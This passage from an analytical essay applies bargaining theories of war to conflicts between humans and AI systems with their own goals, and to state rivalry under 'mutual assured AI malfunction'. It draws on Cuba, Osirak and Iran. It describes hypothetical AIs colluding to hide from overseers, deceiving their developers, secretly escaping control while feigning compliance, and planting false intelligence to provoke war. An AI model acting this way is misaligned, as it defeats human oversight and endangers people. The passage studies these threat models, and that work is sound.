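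Karnofsky replies that a balance of power does not protect people if the AIs on every side are willing to work together. He expects some warning signs and scattered incidents, but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. In civil wars and revolutions, people often hold off attacking until they see a real chance of winning, and then fighting breaks out quickly. Even clear evidence may not be enough, since the committee in *AI 2027* had the evidence and still voted 6–4 to carry on. The calculation overstates humans' chances by counting every leak as a success for them.

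Even so, several independent systems would make hiding much harder, and Lifland's revision counts against his own race ending. He notes that people could probably use the other companies' AIs to watch for a rogue one. How much this helps depends on how independent the systems are. In Veld's scenario, the Chinese AI began as a stolen copy of Agent-2, an earlier version of Agent-4, so their quick agreement is unsurprising. If six leading systems were independent, the chance of everything staying hidden would be 46 percent. If they came from only two original models, and related systems were always exposed or stayed hidden together, it would be 77 percent.

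## Striking before the factories are finished

People who discover that an AI is deceiving them can attack it while it still has few robots. A state can likewise attack a rival that is about to become too strong to challenge. Slow construction gives them months or years to strike. It also makes any given month a poor time to start a war, because they lose little by waiting another month.

### Why a side attacks before it falls behind

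Like two rival AIs, states that agree on who would probably win a war should prefer a settlement that spares them the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments fight anyway. First, governments hide their strength or resolve to get better terms, so each may misjudge the other. Second, even governments that judge each other correctly may not trust each other to keep a deal. The same commitment problem can lead people to halt an AI's growth.

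Fearon argues that a declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even after conquering Saudi Arabia, but with so much oil it could have driven a hard bargain with everyone who needed oil.

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.15, and the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period. If the declining side fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 − 0.15 = 2.35.

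Suppose the declining side's chance of winning will drop to 0.1 in the second period and stay there. To avoid a war, the rising side could give up the entire first prize, worth 1. But from the second period on, the rising side sets the terms, as in Fearon's model, and leaves its opponent only what a war would yield, 0.1 × 4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Peace is then worth at most 1.25 to the declining side, less than war, so it attacks. If its chance drops only to 0.4, the later periods are worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.15 = 1.45. Peace can then be worth up to 2.45, slightly more than war, so a bargain is possible.

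Powell (*War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006) makes the more generous assumption that the rising side has to keep only what it could win by fighting. Peace could then give the declining side up to 1.55 after the large drop and 2.75 after the small one, so it still attacks in the first case but not in the second. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

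A large loss of power can therefore happen without a war if it comes in small steps. In the next table, the declining side's chance falls by 0.1 each period and ends at 0.1, the same level as in the case that led to an attack.

| Period | Chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can give | Share needed now to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 0.90 |
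| 2 | 0.4 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |

The declining side never has a good reason to attack. It receives 2.35 in total, as much as it expected from fighting at the start, but its share shrinks every period until it has nothing. People who made this calculation every year about a growing AI could reasonably postpone war each time until the decision date had passed.

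How slow a shift must be for peace to hold depends on how long the winner keeps the prize. If the same five-period decline came at the start of 50 periods, fighting at once would be worth 24.85 to the declining side and peace at most 9.35, so it would attack. That calculation assumes a single loss of 0.15 from fighting, which is trivial over 50 periods, and Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction of the prize. If war destroyed 15 percent, fighting would still be worth 21.25 against at most 15.6 for peace. A deal becomes possible only if war would destroy about a quarter. A five-year shift that is gradual in a quarrel over fishing rights is therefore sudden in a conflict over permanent control of the Earth, and people who believed that the stakes were permanent would have a strong reason to strike early.

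Fearon points out that the rising side can protect itself by limiting its own growth or giving away some of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make matching gains for this reason. The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to fight this year. Standing orders to disconnect a data centre under stated conditions are a limited form of such a commitment.

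Powell adds a motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Suppose each side has a 0.5 chance of winning and takes half the prize in peacetime, but must spend 0.05 per period on its defences. Over five periods, peace is worth 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 to each side, while war is worth 2.35 because the winner no longer has to pay for defences. President Eisenhower weighed a similar problem in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, but he decided against a preventive war. Guarding against a capable AI could also be expensive, and nobody could say how long it would have to continue.

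### Humans against AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies this theory to a conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He considers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, since a vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain.

He expects the two sides to misjudge each other badly. They have never fought before, and multiple-choice test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war. AIs may also analyse evidence very differently from people, and both sides have a reason to bluff. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Their estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent, and a similar disagreement can stop two AIs from settling. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by explaining how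 it planned to beat them.

Goldstein also expects AI power to grow quickly and in jumps, which makes the commitment problem worse. More data and computing power make models predictably better, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. But Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the abrupt jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared when researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. All-or-nothing scoring may still be appropriate for conflict, because an AI that almost breaks into a power station has achieved nothing.

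Some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, people may want an off-switch, and the AI may want permission to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement would give the AI some more power. Powell's analysis gives more reason for hope, because the two sides can keep bargaining when each concession changes the balance only a little. If war would destroy 15 percent of the prize, a single concession has to move the chance of winning by at least about 0.18 to cause a war. Giving the AI a few more servers each month would stay below that threshold, but letting it guard its own power supply might exceed it.

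If factories are slow to build, an AI's skills and its physical resources grow at different speeds, though Goldstein mostly treats the two together. An AI's skill at hacking or deception could jump within days, while its stock of robots grows by a few percent a month. People therefore have the strongest reason to attack just before the jump, when they have the least evidence that anything is wrong. After the jump, each month's new robots lower people's chances of winning only slightly.

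If war broke out, Goldstein thinks both sides would find it hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a coastline, spare civilians or avoid certain weapons, because each has something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. His proposals include a separate territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, and caps on how fast AI capabilities grow, including limits on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The caps apply Fearon's remedy, in which the rising side grows more slowly to avoid an attack, but an AI that had secretly escaped control could pretend to comply with them.

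### Deterrence by sabotage

States face the same problem with one another. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that a state might attack a rival before the rival could build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) tries to turn that danger into a source of stability. It describes **mutual assured AI malfunction** (MAIM), in which no state bids for sole dominance in AI because each expects its rivals to respond with preventive sabotage.

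The measures escalate from spying on rival projects to covert sabotage, such as an insider spoiling a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them. Physical attacks on data centres come next, followed by wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would tend towards this arrangement anyway but should make it safer by agreeing on what each step means, building data centres far from cities, and using AI-assisted inspections to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

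The plan depends on seeing what a rival is doing. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduced the work of the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who showed why in a model of arming and preventive war. If everyone would see a state arming, the threat of attack deters it from doing so, and peace holds. If a state can arm in secret, its rivals may attack on suspicion, and the more effective such attacks are, the more often they hit states that were not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

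In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Satellites can find data centres, and customs records may reveal chips, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which neither would show. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information about their progress, and expects spying to provoke the other side, since a spy who can measure a rival's project can probably steal from it.

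Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if few large AI projects were bids for dominance. Suppose 5 of every 100 are, and that agencies recognise 80 percent of those but wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. They will flag 4 real bids and 9 or 10 harmless projects. If a state sabotaged every flagged project, about 70 percent of its attacks would hit the wrong target. An AI that controlled some of the computers could add false entries to the list of flagged projects and set the two states against each other.

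States would also have to agree on how much progress is too much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, objects that superintelligence is a much vaguer threshold than a nuclear test, so governments will be tempted to pretend that nobody has crossed it. The deterrent also works only if each side expects the other to act. If a state values success at 100 and being sabotaged at −20, it will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is at least 83 percent likely. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says deterrence requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and still interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

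AI development is harder to interrupt when the hardware is dispersed. The most advanced training now needs large, conspicuous data centres, but Mowshowitz notes that a state could spread the work over many sites if it accepted some inefficiency. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing advanced models, each with some work spread between sites. Project staff also keep backups. Mowshowitz suspects that sabotage would delay a project by only a few months, and that it will become harder for insiders to carry out as AI systems take over more of the work and the checking.

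Limited attacks might not stay limited either. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, whoever strikes first has a 0.7 chance of winning it, and each side would lose 0.15 by fighting. Each side can then expect 0.55 from striking first, so neither will accept less than that in peace, and no division gives both that much. If striking first gave only a 0.6 chance of winning, each would need 0.45 and peace would be possible. Arnold fears that in the run-up to superintelligence, each government may conclude that the other is about to strike and that it must go first.

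In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry about the same dynamic with nuclear weapons. A state may enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems, so both sides may expect to win. Some analysts also fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defence. Fearon doubts this and thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a state may be quick to use its deterrent if it believes the deterrent is vulnerable, even if that belief is false.

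*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think the impulse to sabotage will exist whatever anyone recommends, and that governments can only choose whether to make it orderly. This is a good answer to critics who fear escalation, because refusing to plan would not remove the danger. It is a weaker answer to those who doubt that governments would notice in time, or would act if they did. Mowshowitz cites North Korea, which correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb.

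Two of Rendall's co-authors had already reached a mixed verdict on deterrence in *Against racing to AGI*. They accept that it creates a risk of escalation, including through some official who "doesn't get the word", but say that an unrestrained race does too. Deterrence at least gives researchers more time to make AI safe. They expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep reducing the hardware a project needs. It may also encourage states to build AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police everyone else, which might make the systems more likely to seek power.

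MAIM would protect people from a runaway AI only indirectly, by slowing the states and companies that might create one. Once an AI controlled its developers' computers, the lower rungs of the ladder, hacking and covert tampering, would be of little use, because the AI might be better at both than anyone. Physical attack would remain an option, and governments have some experience of using it against slow projects they feared.

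### Cuba, 1962

The missile sites in Cuba were unfinished when American aircraft photographed them on 14 October 1962, but many of the warheads had already arrived. Ten days earlier, a Soviet freighter, the *Indigirka*, had docked with nuclear warheads for the medium-range missiles and 54 smaller nuclear weapons, some of them suited to use against an invading army. A second ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, brought more later in October, raising the number of smaller weapons to nearly a hundred. American intelligence did not find the warheads during the crisis, and former American officials learned about many of the smaller weapons only at a conference in Havana in 1992.

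Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade, but his generals could not promise that an air strike would destroy every missile. If each of 24 launchers had a 90 percent chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all of them would have been only 8 percent. An invasion force would then have faced weapons it did not know about.

Kennedy's blockade stopped the longer-range missiles from reaching Cuba. It could not stop work at sites that already had missiles, and by the last weekend of the crisis the CIA judged that all 24 medium-range launchers were operational. The Soviet Union still accepted Kennedy's terms because it had far fewer long-range nuclear weapons than the United States and could not have defended Cuba against an American invasion. Early discovery gave the Americans time to avoid the attack that would have been most dangerous, and their other forces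 gave them leverage to bargain, but they did not win by acting before the project was finished.

### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad, before the Iraqis had loaded it with fuel. Goldstein cites the raid as a response to an expected shift in power, since an Iraqi nuclear bomb would have transformed the balance between the two countries.

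The reactor never ran, but it is less clear whether the attack slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the effects were mixed. Before the raid, Iraq had no formal nuclear weapons programme, although some officials wanted the option. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret one. With the reactor gone, his scientists had to enrich uranium, a harder and slower route. The programme was also grossly inefficient, but Iraq was still on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later. According to figures reported by Dan Reiter, another political scientist, the nuclear staff grew from 400 to 7,000.

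The raid also led Iraq to replace one large, visible nuclear site with many hidden ones. When the American-led air campaign began in January 1991, planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the war. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty. The raid may still have been the better choice for Israel, since nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have built a bomb with the reactor intact.

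Osirak is only one case. In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in the Syrian desert, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria may have lacked Iraq's money or scientists, and four years later it had a civil war. A strike seems to set a program back most when the program depends on one facility that its owner cannot replace.

### How often states have attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected data on when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, other countries' nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had recently fought each other, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country building the facility was highly autocratic. Most of the actual attacks, including the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and the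 bombing of Iraq in 1991, came during wars that had already begun.

Peacetime attacks like Osirak were rare. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and did neither. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and could have killed a great many South Koreans even after a successful raid. An AI that threatened mass harm would be relying on the same restraint.

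These findings count against the claim that a superpower would never stand by, since governments usually have, even when the facility was easy to identify and its purpose fairly clear. The findings also suggest that a state might be quick to bomb an old enemy's data centre but slow to suspect an ally, a domestic company or an AI that had caused no trouble, even though the AI could be the greater danger. Nuclear weapons may be a poor guide, because a country can live beside a nuclear-armed rival but could not live beside a superintelligence that wanted its territory. Governments that believed this in time would be more willing to strike.

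### Iran, 2025

The most recent of these campaigns used much more force. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 13.6-tonne bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site near Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

President Trump said that the attack had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which leaked within days, estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. On 2 July, a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Nobody outside Iran could settle the question, because Iran suspended cooperation with the agency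 after the strikes and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

The greatest uncertainty was about uranium that Iran had enriched before the bombing. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. In November 2025 the agency still could not say where all of it was. The bombs had destroyed machinery that took years to build and install, but one lorry can carry a few hundred kilograms of uranium. A trained AI model fits on a handful of disks, and its owner can store copies in several countries before an attack.

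### What a delay is worth

Bombing has mostly delayed its targets, and the value of the delay depends on how fast they can rebuild. If a strike destroys 90 percent of an AI's robots and factories and the rest keep multiplying at the old rate, the AI needs 3.3 doublings to recover. That takes more than three years if its stock doubles every year. If the stock doubles every month, recovery takes a little over three months, and people will have to strike again almost at once. Strikes therefore gain more time when factories grow slowly. An early strike also leaves fewer robots and factories standing in absolute terms, much as early denial did better than late denial in Sytsma's explosive runs.

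The same calculation is less favourable for computing. If better software doubles what each chip can do every six months, an AI that lost 90 percent of its chips would regain its old capacity in about 20 months without making any new ones. Destroying the chip factories as well would help, but it would do enormous harm to everyone else who uses chips.

Iraq's nuclear programme did end after the 1991 war. Because Iraq had lost, it had to accept ceasefire terms that let in international inspectors, who spent years finding and dismantling what the bombing had missed. American searchers in Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that Saddam had given up the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. A coalition that bombed an AI's factories would need the kind of access those inspectors had in every country with enough chips to run a surviving copy, including countries that had taken no part in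 the attack.
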